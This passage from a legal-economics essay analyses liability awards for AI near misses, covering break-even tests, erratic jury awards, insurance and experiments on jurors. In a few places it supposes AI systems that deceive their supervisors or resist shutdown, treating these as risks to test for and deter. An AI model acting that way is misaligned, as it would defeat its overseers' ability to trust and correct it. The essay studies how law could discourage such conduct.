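A court could use the first two rows without settling on a value for p. It could find that a developer should have bought the $50 million precaution and order the developer to pay at least the $50 million it saved. A developer that expected this would buy the cheap precautions. It would gain nothing from buying more expensive ones whose break-even points fall among the experts' estimates, because the court would have no clear answer on whether it should have bought them.

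The method also requires a dollar value for the catastrophe, M. If the catastrophe is extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, the $50 million precaution breaks even at a probability of 1 in 800 million. Almost any precaution would then seem justified, and the dispute would shift from the probability, p, to M.

In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions* (2015), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argues that an agency can have a good reason to choose without having a reason to prefer one option to another. More research may not help, and further delay may be harmful. Even flipping a coin can then be rational, and a judge who demanded a full justification would be asking for something nobody could supply. Vermeule thinks judges should still check that the agency made a reasonable effort to gather information.

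This is a good defence of a legislature that picks 0.2 percent, or an F of 5.8, from a range the experts can't narrow, but a much weaker defence of a jury that does the same. A statute applies one arbitrary figure to every developer, so they can plan for it. A jury would choose its figure after the event for a single defendant, and the next jury could choose another, which is the unpredictability the Supreme Court complained about in *Exxon*.

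*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (2016), by Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, argues that agencies should state their best estimates even if the data are poor. Critics can challenge a published guess, and later officials can correct it as evidence comes in. An official who declines to give a number still has to decide, and nobody can check the guess behind the decision. Break-even analysis also relies on an unstated estimate, since anyone who decides that a $500 million precaution was worth buying has concluded that p was probably above 0.1 percent.

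Their argument is harder to apply to catastrophes than to most regulation, because ten years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish a yearly risk of 0.02 percent from one of 0.2 percent. Officials could more easily correct estimates of how often systems deceive their supervisors or resist shutdown. A legislature could publish a starting value of p for each class of system and lower it for developers whose systems did better on independent tests of those behaviours. A developer whose p fell from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would save the same $1 billion as under Weil's formula, provided the courts allowed an award that large.

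## Whether an erratic award still deters

Juries setting damages for the risk of catastrophe might award $20 million in one case and $50 billion in another on the same evidence. Weil told AXRP that this worries him less than other ways his proposal could fail, because deterrence depends on what developers expect to pay across all the cases they might face. The economics of liability supports his argument only under conditions that many AI developers would not meet.

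### When only the average matters

Suppose a developer spends x on precautions. Let q(x) be the chance of a near miss, which falls as x rises, and let A be the award that follows one. The developer can't predict A, but it knows that A is equally likely to be any of n figures, A₁ to Aₙ. Its expected total cost is

x + q(x) × (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/n = x + q(x)E[A]

where E[A] is the mean award. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about expected cost, chooses x to make this total as small as possible. It stops spending when one more dollar of precautions would save exactly one dollar of expected awards:

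−q′(x)E[A] = 1

A risk-neutral developer that could pay any of the possible awards bases its precautions on the average award, so random error around that average doesn't change them. If five juries each adopt a different estimate from the test case, their awards average $12.4 billion. The developer would take the same precautions if every jury awarded exactly $12.4 billion.

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, get the same result for a livestock business under water pollution law. Its penalty might depend on how many fish its waste harms, which it can't know beforehand. If the highest possible penalty rises and the lowest falls by the same amount, the business doesn't expect to pay more or change its precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, also shows that a court can charge every injurer the average harm of an accident instead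 of the actual harm without weakening deterrence.

The mean award must still be N/q if the developer is to expect to pay N. This follows the usual economic argument for punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If courts catch one polluter in ten, each one caught should pay ten times the harm.

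### When accuracy is worth paying for

Even if random error is harmless, courts may gain from better estimates of p. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, conclude that whether they do depends on what injurers know when they choose their precautions. A driver can't tell whether the pedestrian he might hit is a surgeon or a student. *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (Kaplow 2015) points out that calculating how much an injury will reduce a particular victim's earnings can therefore be a pure waste of resources as far as deterrence is concerned.

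An AI developer often knows more than the driver about how much harm to expect. Suppose half of all systems each carry $200 million of expected harm and the other half $3.8 billion, for an average of $2 billion. A $500 million precaution would halve the harm from either kind, and each developer expects to pay the full amount that courts charge for its system. If courts charge the average for every system, the precaution saves each developer $1 billion, so they all buy it, even for the safer systems, where it prevents only $100 million of harm. If the awards are accurate, only developers who know they have a dangerous system buy it.

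Accurate awards also give developers a reason to find out which kind of system they have. In this example, a developer that doesn't know would pay up to $200 million for a test to find out, but would pay nothing for it if courts charged everyone the average.

The parties to a lawsuit have their own reasons to pay for accuracy. Plaintiffs with evidence that would move a jury from $2 billion to $10 billion stand to gain $8 billion, even if the developer could not have known about that evidence beforehand. Kaplow suggests that courts might sometimes do better by committing to ignore true information. This need not conflict with Chiang's worry that a forgiving court leaves plaintiffs with too little reason to gather evidence, because Chiang's plaintiffs expect new evidence to leave the average award unchanged. Plaintiffs who already know that the evidence favors them will pay a great deal to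 present it.

A court setting a near-miss award therefore most needs to be accurate about how the developer's own system behaves, which the developer can learn beforehand. It could use the same rough figure in every case for the chance that society would manage to contain a dangerous system, with little loss of deterrence.

### Awards a developer cannot pay

The result about averages assumes that the developer can pay whatever a jury awards. A developer with $10 billion loses $10 billion whether the jury awards $10 billion or $50 billion, so the highest awards no longer make up for the lowest. If the five juries are equally likely, it expects a near miss to cost it

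($0.02 + $0.2 + $2 + $10 + $10 billion)/5 = $4.4 billion.

The table compares this with what the developer would pay if every jury awarded the mean.

| Developer's assets | Every jury awards $12.4 billion | Juries adopt different estimates |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $4.4 billion |
| $20 billion | $12.4 billion | $6.4 billion |
| $50 billion | $12.4 billion | $12.4 billion |

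The reward for improving safety shrinks even more. Suppose the developer halves p and every jury halves its award. A developer that could pay in full would expect to save $6.2 billion after a near miss. A developer with only $10 billion would expect to save $1.2 billion, because an award cut from $50 billion to $25 billion would still take everything it has. If every jury awarded the mean, the developer with $10 billion would save $3.8 billion.

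Whether $4.4 billion is too little depends on which expert is right. If the middle expert is right, the correct award is $2 billion, so the developer is still overcharged. In that case, the developer's limited assets happen to offset part of the error in the mean.

A legal cap on awards has the same effect as limited assets. Suppose the right award is $2 billion and a legislature caps awards at that amount. The three highest awards in the test case become $2 billion each, the two lowest are unchanged, and the mean falls to $1.24 billion. A cap set at the right award therefore makes the average too low unless juries never award less than the cap.

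### Firms that fear large losses

A firm that can pay may still prefer a steady cost to an erratic one with the same average. Baker and Raskolnikov list several reasons: managers may impose their own dislike of risk on the firm, and the firm may be short of cash or anxious to avoid bankruptcy.

Suppose a developer has $60 billion, enough to pay any of the five awards, and a 10 percent chance of a near miss. It values its wealth logarithmically, so losing half its wealth is equally bad however much it has. The table shows the most it would pay to eliminate the risk of an award.

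| Developer | Every jury awards $12.4 billion | Juries adopt different estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $1.24 billion | $1.24 billion |
| Risk-averse | $1.38 billion | $2.37 billion |

With erratic juries, the risk-averse developer would spend $2 billion on a precaution that reduced its expected awards by only $1.24 billion. It would also abandon a product that would earn $2 billion apart from this liability, though it would launch the same product if every jury awarded $12.4 billion. Shavell finds that when injurers are risk-averse and can't insure, the best level of damages is somewhat below the harm, because full damages impose too much risk on them.

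Fear of bankruptcy can also counteract the problem of limited assets. Two of the five juries would bankrupt a developer with $10 billion in assets. If the developer halved p, only one would, because the other's award would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. Shareholders would see this change as a modest saving, but managers who expected to lose their jobs in a bankruptcy might work hard to achieve it. A court can't easily tell which attitude guides a particular company's decisions, so it can't adjust the award to correct for either one.

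### A vague standard of care

Under negligence, erratic awards matter much less if the standard of care is clear. Suppose a developer can avoid liability by buying a $100 million precaution, and the chance of a near miss without it is 10 percent. Skipping the precaution would cost the developer an expected $200 million if juries always awarded $2 billion, or $1.24 billion if awards varied as in the test case. With varying awards and only $10 billion in assets, the developer would still expect to lose $444 million. It buys the precaution in all three cases because the expected loss exceeds $100 million.

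But nobody has written a standard that says clearly how much care an advanced AI system requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that a vague standard can lead even a risk-neutral firm to take too much care or too little. Let h(x) be the expected harm when the developer spends x, and F(x) the chance that a court will find this much care inadequate. If a negligent developer pays for all the harm, its expected cost is

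x + F(x)h(x).

More care reduces both h and F. The developer gets only part of the benefit from reducing h, because it might have escaped liability anyway, and this encourages too little care. Reducing F helps the developer avoid the entire bill, which encourages too much. The developer takes too much care if, at the level that is best for society,

−F′(x)h(x) > −(1 − F(x))h′(x).

Suppose expected harm is $2 billion and the chance of a negligence finding is 50 percent, so the developer expects to pay $1 billion. A further precaution would reduce expected harm by 10 percent, or $200 million. If it reduces the chance of a negligence finding only to 49 percent, the expected payment falls to $882 million. The developer would then spend at most $118 million on the precaution, which is too little. If the same precaution impresses juries and reduces the chance to 30 percent, the expected payment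 falls to $540 million. The developer would then spend up to $460 million to prevent $200 million of harm.

Shavell's survey suggests that a slightly vague legal standard tends to make firms take too much care, because a modest extra effort makes them fairly safe from liability. When the standard is very vague, one more precaution hardly changes the odds of being held liable. For most precautions, AI developers are probably closer to facing a very vague standard, although they might still overspend on those that look best in court, such as a published audit.

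Multiplying damages can make matters worse. The traditional remedy for a 50 percent chance of escaping liability is to double the damages. In the example, if the precaution hardly affects the verdict, doubling raises the most the developer would spend from $118 million to $236 million, which is close to the right figure. If the precaution impresses juries, doubling raises it from $460 million to $920 million, and the court should have cut damages by more than half instead. Calfee and Craswell find that the traditional multiplier works properly if a negligent firm pays only for the harm beyond what reasonable care would have left. But a court could calculate that harm only if it knew what reasonable care was.

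This gives Weil an argument for strict liability. If the developer must pay no matter how careful it was, the uncertainty is mainly about the size of the award, which does not distort the incentives of a risk-neutral firm that can pay.

### When the average is wrong

Weil's condition is that juries must not be biased in one direction, which is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but half of juries award ten times too much ($20 billion) and half award ten times too little ($200 million). The mean award is then $10.1 billion, about five times what it should be, even though juries err high as often as they err low. The errors cancel out only if juries are as likely to award a billion dollars too much as a billion dollars too little, and people who disagree by factors of ten seldom err that way.

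The multiplier has a similar bias. Suppose the true chance of a near miss is 10 percent, so the court should multiply N by 10. If the court estimates the chance at 5 percent half the time and 15 percent the other half, its estimates are right on average. But the resulting multipliers, 20 and 6.7, average 13.3, so the developer expects to pay a third too much.

Shavell points out that under strict liability, damages that are too high on average lead firms to take excessive precautions and do too little of the activity. Damages that are too low have the opposite effects. A legislature that knew the size of the bias could correct it by scaling every award up or down. But to know the bias in near-miss cases, the legislature would first have to know the right value of p, and then it wouldn't need juries to estimate it.

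### An award that ignores the developer's own care

An award can have the right average and still give developers no reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose juries take p from surveys about AI in general and award $2 billion after every near miss. A developer that halves the risk from its own system would still face the same award, because the surveys wouldn't change.

The table shows how much a developer would expect to save by taking various precautions. At the start, N is $2 billion and the chance of a near miss is 10 percent.

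| Precaution | Award is N/q | Award is N | Award is always $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves p but not q | $1 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| Halves q but not p | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Halves both | $1 billion | $150 million | $100 million |

The developer's gain in the N/q column matches the reduction in expected uninsurable harm. With a fixed award, the developer gains only by preventing near misses. An award of N produces a gain between these two, which is a reason to prefer N/q if a court can estimate q and the developer can pay the larger sum.

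Kathryn Spier, an economist whom Shavell cites, identified the general principle in 1994 that accurate awards matter even when injurers don't know how much harm they will do, provided that their care affects its likely size. An AI developer's precautions can have this effect.

Weil's standard avoids this problem if juries follow it, because it concerns only the risk from the system at issue. A jury could start from a survey and adjust the figure using tests of the system, which would restore part of the developer's reward for reducing risk. If the jury cut its estimate by a quarter when the true risk had fallen by half, the developer would save $500 million instead of $1 billion under an award of N/q.

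Awards that don't respond to p, the probability of catastrophe, are a more serious problem than random error because scaling the awards can't fix it. Doubling such an award still gives the developer no reward for lowering p.

### Whether insurance would steady the signal

Compulsory insurance could replace an occasional, unpredictable award with a regular premium. If the insurer covers the whole award and charges exactly what it expects to pay, the premium is q × E[A]. For the test case's five awards and a 10 percent chance of a near miss, that is $1.24 billion. A developer with $10 billion and no insurance would expect to pay only $444 million. If the developer halved p and the insurer adjusted the premium to match, the premium would fall by $622 million, five times what the developer would save without insurance.

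Shavell finds that compulsory full coverage produces the right precautions if the insurer can observe them and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, the developer pays the same premium however careless it is, and full insurance weakens deterrence further. Some jurisdictions also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a legislature that required such coverage for near-miss awards might have to change that rule first.

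Insurers may not be able to cover the largest awards. With $20 billion of coverage and $10 billion of its own, the developer could pay up to $30 billion. The expected payment after a near miss would rise from $4.4 billion to $8.4 billion, still short of the full $12.4 billion. Current AI policies probably cover much less. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could offer explicit AI coverage with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they work together on data, standards and catastrophe models. Contributors to the paper include Weil and many employees of insurers and brokers, which have an interest in a larger market. Trout and colleagues say ordinary policies won't be enough for society-wide disasters, including a loss of control over AI, and suggest a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

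Pricing is another obstacle. Insurers usually base premiums on past claims, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so old claims soon become a poor guide. They recommend using test results for the system and details of its safeguards instead. This would help premiums reflect how careful a developer is. Most insurers do not yet price this way, because much of their AI exposure comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

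*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements about their coverage. It lists six conditions for a risk to be insurable, including that insurers can estimate its probability and severity, that losses are largely independent of one another, and that the largest possible loss has a limit. It treats the failure of an AI model shared by many businesses as the clearest new obstacle, because all of them could file claims at once. Near-miss awards would strain the same conditions, since a $50 billion verdict against one developer could raise the expected award against every other developer on the same day.

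Competition between insurers could make the signal worse. Before any court had made a near-miss award, insurers might disagree about the likely amount as much as the five experts do. A developer would buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate. At a 10 percent chance of a near miss, an insurer that expected an award of $20 million would charge $2 million, compared with $1.24 billion for one that expected the mean. The insurer with the lower estimate might then be unable to pay a large award.

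In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes a narrower requirement that would avoid some of this. A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks only, and no developer could meet the requirement through an insurer it wholly owned. With one insurer, developers couldn't shop around for the most optimistic estimate. Their bills would be steadier, but the insurer would still need its own estimates of q and E[A], and premiums would reward safety only if they differed between developers. If the insurer allowed for its uncertainty by charging for the highest award, it would set the premium at $5 billion, about four times the expected payment.

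### Evidence from firms

There is little evidence on whether unpredictable awards change what firms do. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998) compared American states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no significant deterrent effect on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries or other outcomes that punitive damages ought to improve. One possible explanation is that national companies use the same safety practices everywhere, so punitive damages in some states also make the others safer. This would hide part of the effect, but probably not all of it, because differences between states in workers' compensation do affect workplace safety.

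The comparison tests whether punitive damages deter at all, not whether steadier ones would deter more. Ordinary punitive damages are also rare and usually far below $2 billion, so a weak effect from them doesn't show that near-miss awards would fail. But a weak effect does make it risky to assume developers would respond as precisely as the model predicts.

Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey in which the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on what tax planning the authorities allowed. Three quarters said yes. Risk aversion could explain this, but Baker and Raskolnikov offer another explanation that applies even to risk-neutral firms. When regulators concentrate on the worst violations, a firm they mistake for a bad offender is more likely to face a penalty, while a firm they mistake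 for a model of compliance gains nothing from the error. The survey concerned unclear rules, however, and a business that would pay for clarity about tax might not take more care if damages became easier to predict.

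## Whether jurors can turn a risk into dollars

Erratic awards can still deter if they are right on average and fall when the risk falls. Whether juries could meet those conditions depends on how people handle probabilities and large sums. Experiments on punitive damages have involved ordinary injuries, not near misses, but they have tested several of the tasks a jury would face in a near-miss case.

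### Shared outrage and scattered dollars

The best-known experiment, *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), found that people largely agree on how badly a company has behaved but not on how much it should pay. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short personal injury cases. In every case, an injured customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated the outrageousness of the company's conduct from 0 to 6, a second rated on a similar scale how severely to punish it, and a third named a sum in punitive damages.

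Men and women, rich and poor, and different ethnic groups ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment they deserved. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) then tested whether juries would agree. They simulated each jury by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median. They did this for 28 versions of the cases, repeated the process, and measured how well one set of verdicts predicted another, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

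| What the simulated juries decided | Correlation between sets of verdicts |
|---|---|
| Outrageousness, from 0 to 6 | 0.87 |
| Severity of punishment, from 0 to 6 | 0.89 |
| Dollars | 0.42 |

In one case the median award was $2 million, but 95 percent of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

The researchers blame the dollar scale, which starts at zero and has no upper limit. A rating scale has two ends, each with a description. Psychologists who ask people to put numbers on the loudness of tones usually fix a reference point, called a modulus, such as calling a certain tone 5. Without one, each listener invents their own scale. If one listener calls a tone 200 and a louder tone 500, another who calls the first tone 10 will probably call the second 25. They agree that the second tone is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20. Jurors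 who set punitive damages have no modulus either.

A jury that followed Weil's formula would avoid part of this problem, because it would estimate a probability, which must be between 0 and 1. But all five estimates in the test case are 0.05 or lower. A juror who thinks the danger is "small" has no reference point for choosing 1 in 500 over 1 in 50,000, even though that choice makes the award 100 times as large.

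### What deliberation does

The members of simulated juries never talk to each other. To test whether discussion helps, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix and formed 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Each juror watched a video about one of 15 injury cases and judged it alone. Each jury then had half an hour to agree unanimously on a sum of money and a punishment rating from 0 to 8.

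Discussion raised the large awards. In the five cases with the highest awards, the median award averaged $750,000 for individuals and $3.7 million for juries. In the five lowest, it averaged $25,000 for individuals and $30,000 for juries. In 21 percent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had wanted beforehand. Psychologists call this shift group polarization. A group that leans one way moves further in that direction because its members hear more arguments for that side and adjust their positions when they learn what the others think. The correlation between sets of juries was 0.69 for punishment ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards.

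Deliberation widened the spread of awards in dollars but reduced the ratio between high and low awards. The table shows the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile in four of the cases.

| Case | Individuals | Ratio | Juries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking sulphur injures a seaman | $150,000 to $15 million | 100 | $1 million to $50 million | 50 |
| Child swallows allergy pills | $50,000 to $10 million | 200 | $1 million to $50 million | 50 |
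| Motorcycle brakes fail | $25,000 to $5 million | 200 | $200,000 to $10 million | 50 |
| Store employee raped in a mall car park | $30,000 to $3.25 million | 108 | $200,000 to $4 million | 20 |

The ratio also fell in the other three cases where the 10th percentile was above zero. Some of this decline would happen without any discussion, since a verdict that combines six opinions tends to vary less than one opinion. The decline is still relevant to near misses, because experts' estimates of p also differ by multiples.

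Schkade and colleagues also report that differences between the cases explained only 10 percent of the variation in juries' dollar awards, but 54 percent of the variation in the logarithms of those awards, about the same as for punishment ratings. Jurors therefore seem much better at judging the order of magnitude of an award than at choosing the exact sum, which is what a developer would have to pay.

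Polarization might be weaker in a near-miss trial. Earlier research found that groups split evenly between two extremes tend to move toward the middle, and some jurors would probably arrive very worried about AI while others would think the danger absurd. A jury that mostly leaned one way could still end up with a more extreme p than most of its members started with.

### The pull of a requested sum

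People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they consider, an effect called anchoring. *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (Chapman and Bornstein, 1996) found this effect in personal injury verdicts, where larger requests led to larger awards.

*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) describes and criticizes a 1999 experiment by Hastie, Schkade and Payne on anchoring in punitive damages. Mock jurors watched a 35-minute presentation about a company that had recklessly spilled a toxic chemical and already paid $24.5 million in compensation and fines. The researchers varied the sum the plaintiffs' lawyer requested, and jurors awarded more when he asked for more.

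Vidmar objects that these jurors heard nothing from the defence. Some experiments on compensation have given jurors a second figure. When Saks and colleagues gave mock jurors both a low and a high figure, the average award matched that of jurors who saw no figures, and the awards varied less. Marti and Wissler varied the amounts each side suggested for pain and suffering, and both figures influenced the awards. Larger requests from the plaintiff raised awards, but an extreme request lowered them.

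In a near-miss trial, the evidence would include an extreme anchor, because the plaintiffs can't explain the formula to the jury without giving a value for M, and $1 trillion is 100,000 times the $10 million in compensation. A juror inclined to award $20 million who moved only 1 percent of the way toward $1 trillion would arrive at about $10 billion. Jurors might instead find the figure ridiculous and award less, as in Marti and Wissler's experiment. The developer's lawyers would have their own anchor, because an expert who puts p at 0.002 percent is in effect suggesting $20 million.

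Patent lawyers are having a similar argument. In *Damages Done*, Stroud (2025) argues that an outrageous figure pushes a jury toward a higher award even when the figure has little to do with the facts, so judges must keep unsupported figures out. Stroud is general counsel of Unified Patents, which filed a brief supporting Google in *EcoFactor*, the thermostat case. The appeals court has not settled how strict judges should be. In January 2026, a dissenting judge in *Barry v. DePuy Synthes* wrote that the majority's decision would undermine trial judges' ability to act as gatekeepers.

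Even a strict judge would find it hard to exclude M for being huge, because a catastrophe would cost a huge amount and the formula requires a figure.

Having judges set the awards might not solve the problem either. Stroud cites a study of land valuation cases in Taiwan that found strong evidence of anchoring in the decisions of three-judge panels.

### Whether jurors follow a deterrence formula

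Weil wants jurors to charge for a risk, but people who set punitive damages seem mainly to express how much they think the defendant deserves to suffer. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) tested this in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, using the standard economic rule that courts should multiply damages when injurers are likely to escape liability. They gave 699 people in Phoenix three injury cases, each with $200,000 in compensation, and described victims in such situations as obtaining compensation 1 time in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5.

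The middle column gives the multiplied damages minus the $200,000 in compensation. The last column gives the mock jurors' average awards, which the researchers calculated from logarithms.

| Chance that a victim is compensated | Punitive award under the rule | Mock jurors' average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $890,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $970,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1.01 million |

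The jurors' awards rose slightly where the rule requires them to fall, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had told participants that punitive damages were partly for deterrence, but had not taught them the rule. The experiment therefore shows only that people don't apply the rule unprompted. In a near-miss case, a jury would probably not divide N by q, the chance of the near miss, unless the court told it to.

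Some people reject the rule even when they understand it. In a second study, Schkade and colleagues questioned 84 law students at the University of Chicago, who generally learn deterrence theory in their first year. Three quarters opposed raising tax penalties in a state with fewer tax agents, although cheats there were less likely to be caught, and 84 percent disagreed with a judge who cancelled punitive damages against a reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue.

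Explicit instructions have not worked well. Viscusi, in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, gave 353 jury-eligible citizens formulas for punitive damages and asked them to apply them to several cases. Few calculated the correct figure. When a plaintiff's lawyer requested a sum, or the press had reported similar awards, people based their awards on that number instead of the formula.

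If jurors struggle with the arithmetic, a judge can do the multiplication. Unwillingness to use the formula is harder to fix, because jurors who know it can choose inputs that give the result they want. A jury that thought $100 million was a fair punishment, and knew that M was $1 trillion, could report that p was 0.01 percent.

Jurors may also punish the behaviour that near-miss damages are supposed to encourage. *Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency* (Viscusi 2002) found that mock jurors penalized companies for weighing risks against costs, although the size of the award varied with how the company presented its analysis. Suppose a developer estimates p at 0.01 percent and declines to spend $500 million on a precaution that would halve it. The precaution would prevent only $50 million of expected harm, so the decision is correct on the developer's own estimate. A jury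 might still see the developer as having put a price on human extinction and chosen to save money. Developers that expected this reaction would have a reason not to estimate p.

### Hindsight and very small probabilities

Weil's formula requires jurors to judge the risk as it appeared at deployment, although they know what happened next. Their judgment may be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book that reports some twenty experiments on mock jurors and includes evidence of bias in how they judge the earlier riskiness of a defendant's conduct.

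In a near-miss case, hindsight could affect the two probabilities differently. Jurors know that the patients fell ill, so they would probably overestimate q. If they put q at 30 percent when it was really 10 percent, an award of N/q would fall from $20 billion to $6.7 billion. The effect on p is harder to predict. Jurors might think the catastrophe was unlikely because it never happened, or they might think it was narrowly avoided after hearing how the system deceived its supervisors. Experiments about accidents that did happen can't show which reaction would be stronger.

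Jurors may also fail to distinguish between very small probabilities. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that the sums people name in surveys and trials are better understood as expressions of an attitude than as prices. This would explain scope insensitivity, the tendency of these sums to vary too little with the quantity at stake. Their argument is not a test of tiny probabilities, but it suggests how jurors might treat them. A juror who feels the same dread at 1 in 500 as at 1 in 50,000 would make the same award, so a developer that reduced its risk a hundredfold would owe the same punitive damages.

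The experiment on the chance of compensation somewhat supports this worry. It presented the odds as frequencies, which people understand more easily than decimals, and a twentyfold difference in them still had no clear effect.

### What real juries have awarded

Punitive awards look much more orderly in court records than in the experiments. The law professor Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found a strong correlation between compensatory and punitive damages in real verdicts. In a later study of 45 of the largest American counties in 1996, they found that judges and juries awarded punitive damages about equally often and in about the same ratio to compensation. Juries' awards varied more, but very few exceeded what a judge might have awarded.

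Vidmar cites these studies against the experimenters, along with Florida data he collected with Mary Rose. In 270 cases between 1988 and 2000, the median punitive award was 0.7 times the compensation. At least half of the twenty largest awards led to a reduced payment or none. In six of those twenty cases, the defendant had no lawyer.

The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Eisenberg and colleagues analysed the logarithms of awards, and the Phoenix juries were also fairly consistent on that scale. Sunstein and colleagues accept Eisenberg's finding, but point out that even when the logarithm is predictable, identical cases can still end in either a modest loss or a disastrous one. The experimenters also set compensation at $200,000 in every case, so mock jurors couldn't use it to distinguish cases as real jurors can.

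This kind of regularity would make near-miss awards easy to predict, but the awards would hardly reflect the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two systems each cause $10 million of injuries, but p is 0.02 percent for one and 2 percent for the other. Juries that followed the Florida median would award about $7 million in both cases, whereas awards scaled to the risk would be $200 million and $20 billion.

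Court data also cast doubt on the experiment in which mock jurors ignored the standard of proof. In *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, McMichael and Viscusi (2017) studied trial verdicts and found that a lower standard makes punitive damages both more likely and larger. One possible reason is that judges also apply the standard and can stop a weak claim before it reaches a jury.

### How far to trust the experiments

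Exxon paid for much of the experimental research and cited it while appealing the verdict over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers disclosed the funding and said Exxon was not responsible for their conclusions. Vidmar had also taken a side. He and Eisenberg drafted a Supreme Court brief that disputed the researchers' policy claims.

Vidmar's criticisms of the experiments' design are more useful than knowing who funded the research. The case descriptions in the Texas study had a median length of eight sentences. A typical case description in the Phoenix study had 13 sentences, only two of which gave the defendant's side. He argues that such one-sided material could by itself have pushed discussion toward higher awards.

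A more realistic experiment supports him. Landsman and colleagues showed mock jurors a two-and-a-half-hour video of a trial, with actors playing the judge and both sides' lawyers. The juries' awards varied much less than the amounts their members had favoured before deliberating. Saks, who worked on the experiment, told Vidmar that juries could be expected to award less than individual jurors when one trial covered all the issues.

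This weakens the claim that deliberation inflates awards, particularly for a near-miss trial, where both sides would call experts. It has less bearing on the findings about anchoring and formulas. A longer trial would give jurors more evidence about p, but also more numbers to anchor on.

### Remedies

Sunstein and colleagues tested one remedy on their own data. Simulated juries rated how severely to punish the defendant, and a formula based on the whole sample's answers converted each rating into dollars. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted awards were closer to the whole sample's median award than the awards juries set directly in dollars. In the median case, the error was more than twice as large when juries set the dollars themselves. The method suits awards meant to express public outrage. In a near-miss case, it would reproduce the amount the public wanted to charge, which might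 be far from N.

Larger juries also reduce scatter. Increasing the simulated juries from 12 members to 30 raised the correlation for dollar awards from 0.42 to 0.80. But a larger jury can't correct an error that most people share, such as ignoring the difference between a risk of 1 in 500 and one of 1 in 50,000.

A court could also give jurors the missing reference point. When Saks and colleagues told mock jurors about typical awards for similar injuries, the jurors' awards for pain and suffering varied much less. There are no awards for near misses that a court could use this way. The court could describe familiar risks instead, but Grace and colleagues reported that people's estimates of existential risk fell sharply when the question listed the odds of other unlikely events. The choice of comparisons could therefore change the award as much as the testimony did.

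The experiment by Landsman and colleagues also tested bifurcated trials, in which the jury decides liability first and punitive damages later. The paper's title calls the effects of splitting the trial "paradoxical". In a near-miss case that was split this way, jurors would not hear the $1 trillion figure while deciding whether the developer was liable, but they would hear it before choosing the amount of punitive damages.

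A special verdict limited to p would deal with that anchor more directly. A legislature would fix M, the jury would estimate p without hearing M, and the judge would multiply the two. If p and M are each uncertain by a factor of 10, taking M away from the jury reduces the typical variation between awards from a factor of 26 to a factor of 10. Any error in M would remain, but it would be the same for every developer. None of the experiments above tested such a verdict. The experts' estimates of p would still act as anchors, and hindsight would still affect the jury's estimate.

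The verdict form could list probabilities, each ten times the last, since mock jurors were more consistent about orders of magnitude than about exact sums. But Sunstein and colleagues found that people who judge one case on its own tend to place it near the middle of a bounded scale. If the list ran from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 20, the range of the test case, a jury that chose the middle would pick about 1 in 1,000 and award $1 billion. If the list started at 1 in 50 million instead, the middle would be about 1 in 32,000 and the award about $32 million. Whoever drafts the form could therefore change the award about thirtyfold by choosing the range.

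## When courts have already priced a probability

Juries in many American states already multiply a probability by a dollar value, as Weil asks them to do. They do so mostly in lawsuits against doctors whose mistakes reduced the chances of survival of patients who were already likely to die.

### Lost chances of survival

Ordinarily, a plaintiff must prove that negligence more likely than not caused a death to recover any damages. A family therefore collects full damages if a doctor's mistake destroyed a 51 percent chance of survival, but nothing if the chance was 49 percent. The loss of chance doctrine avoids this jump by awarding damages for the lost chance itself.

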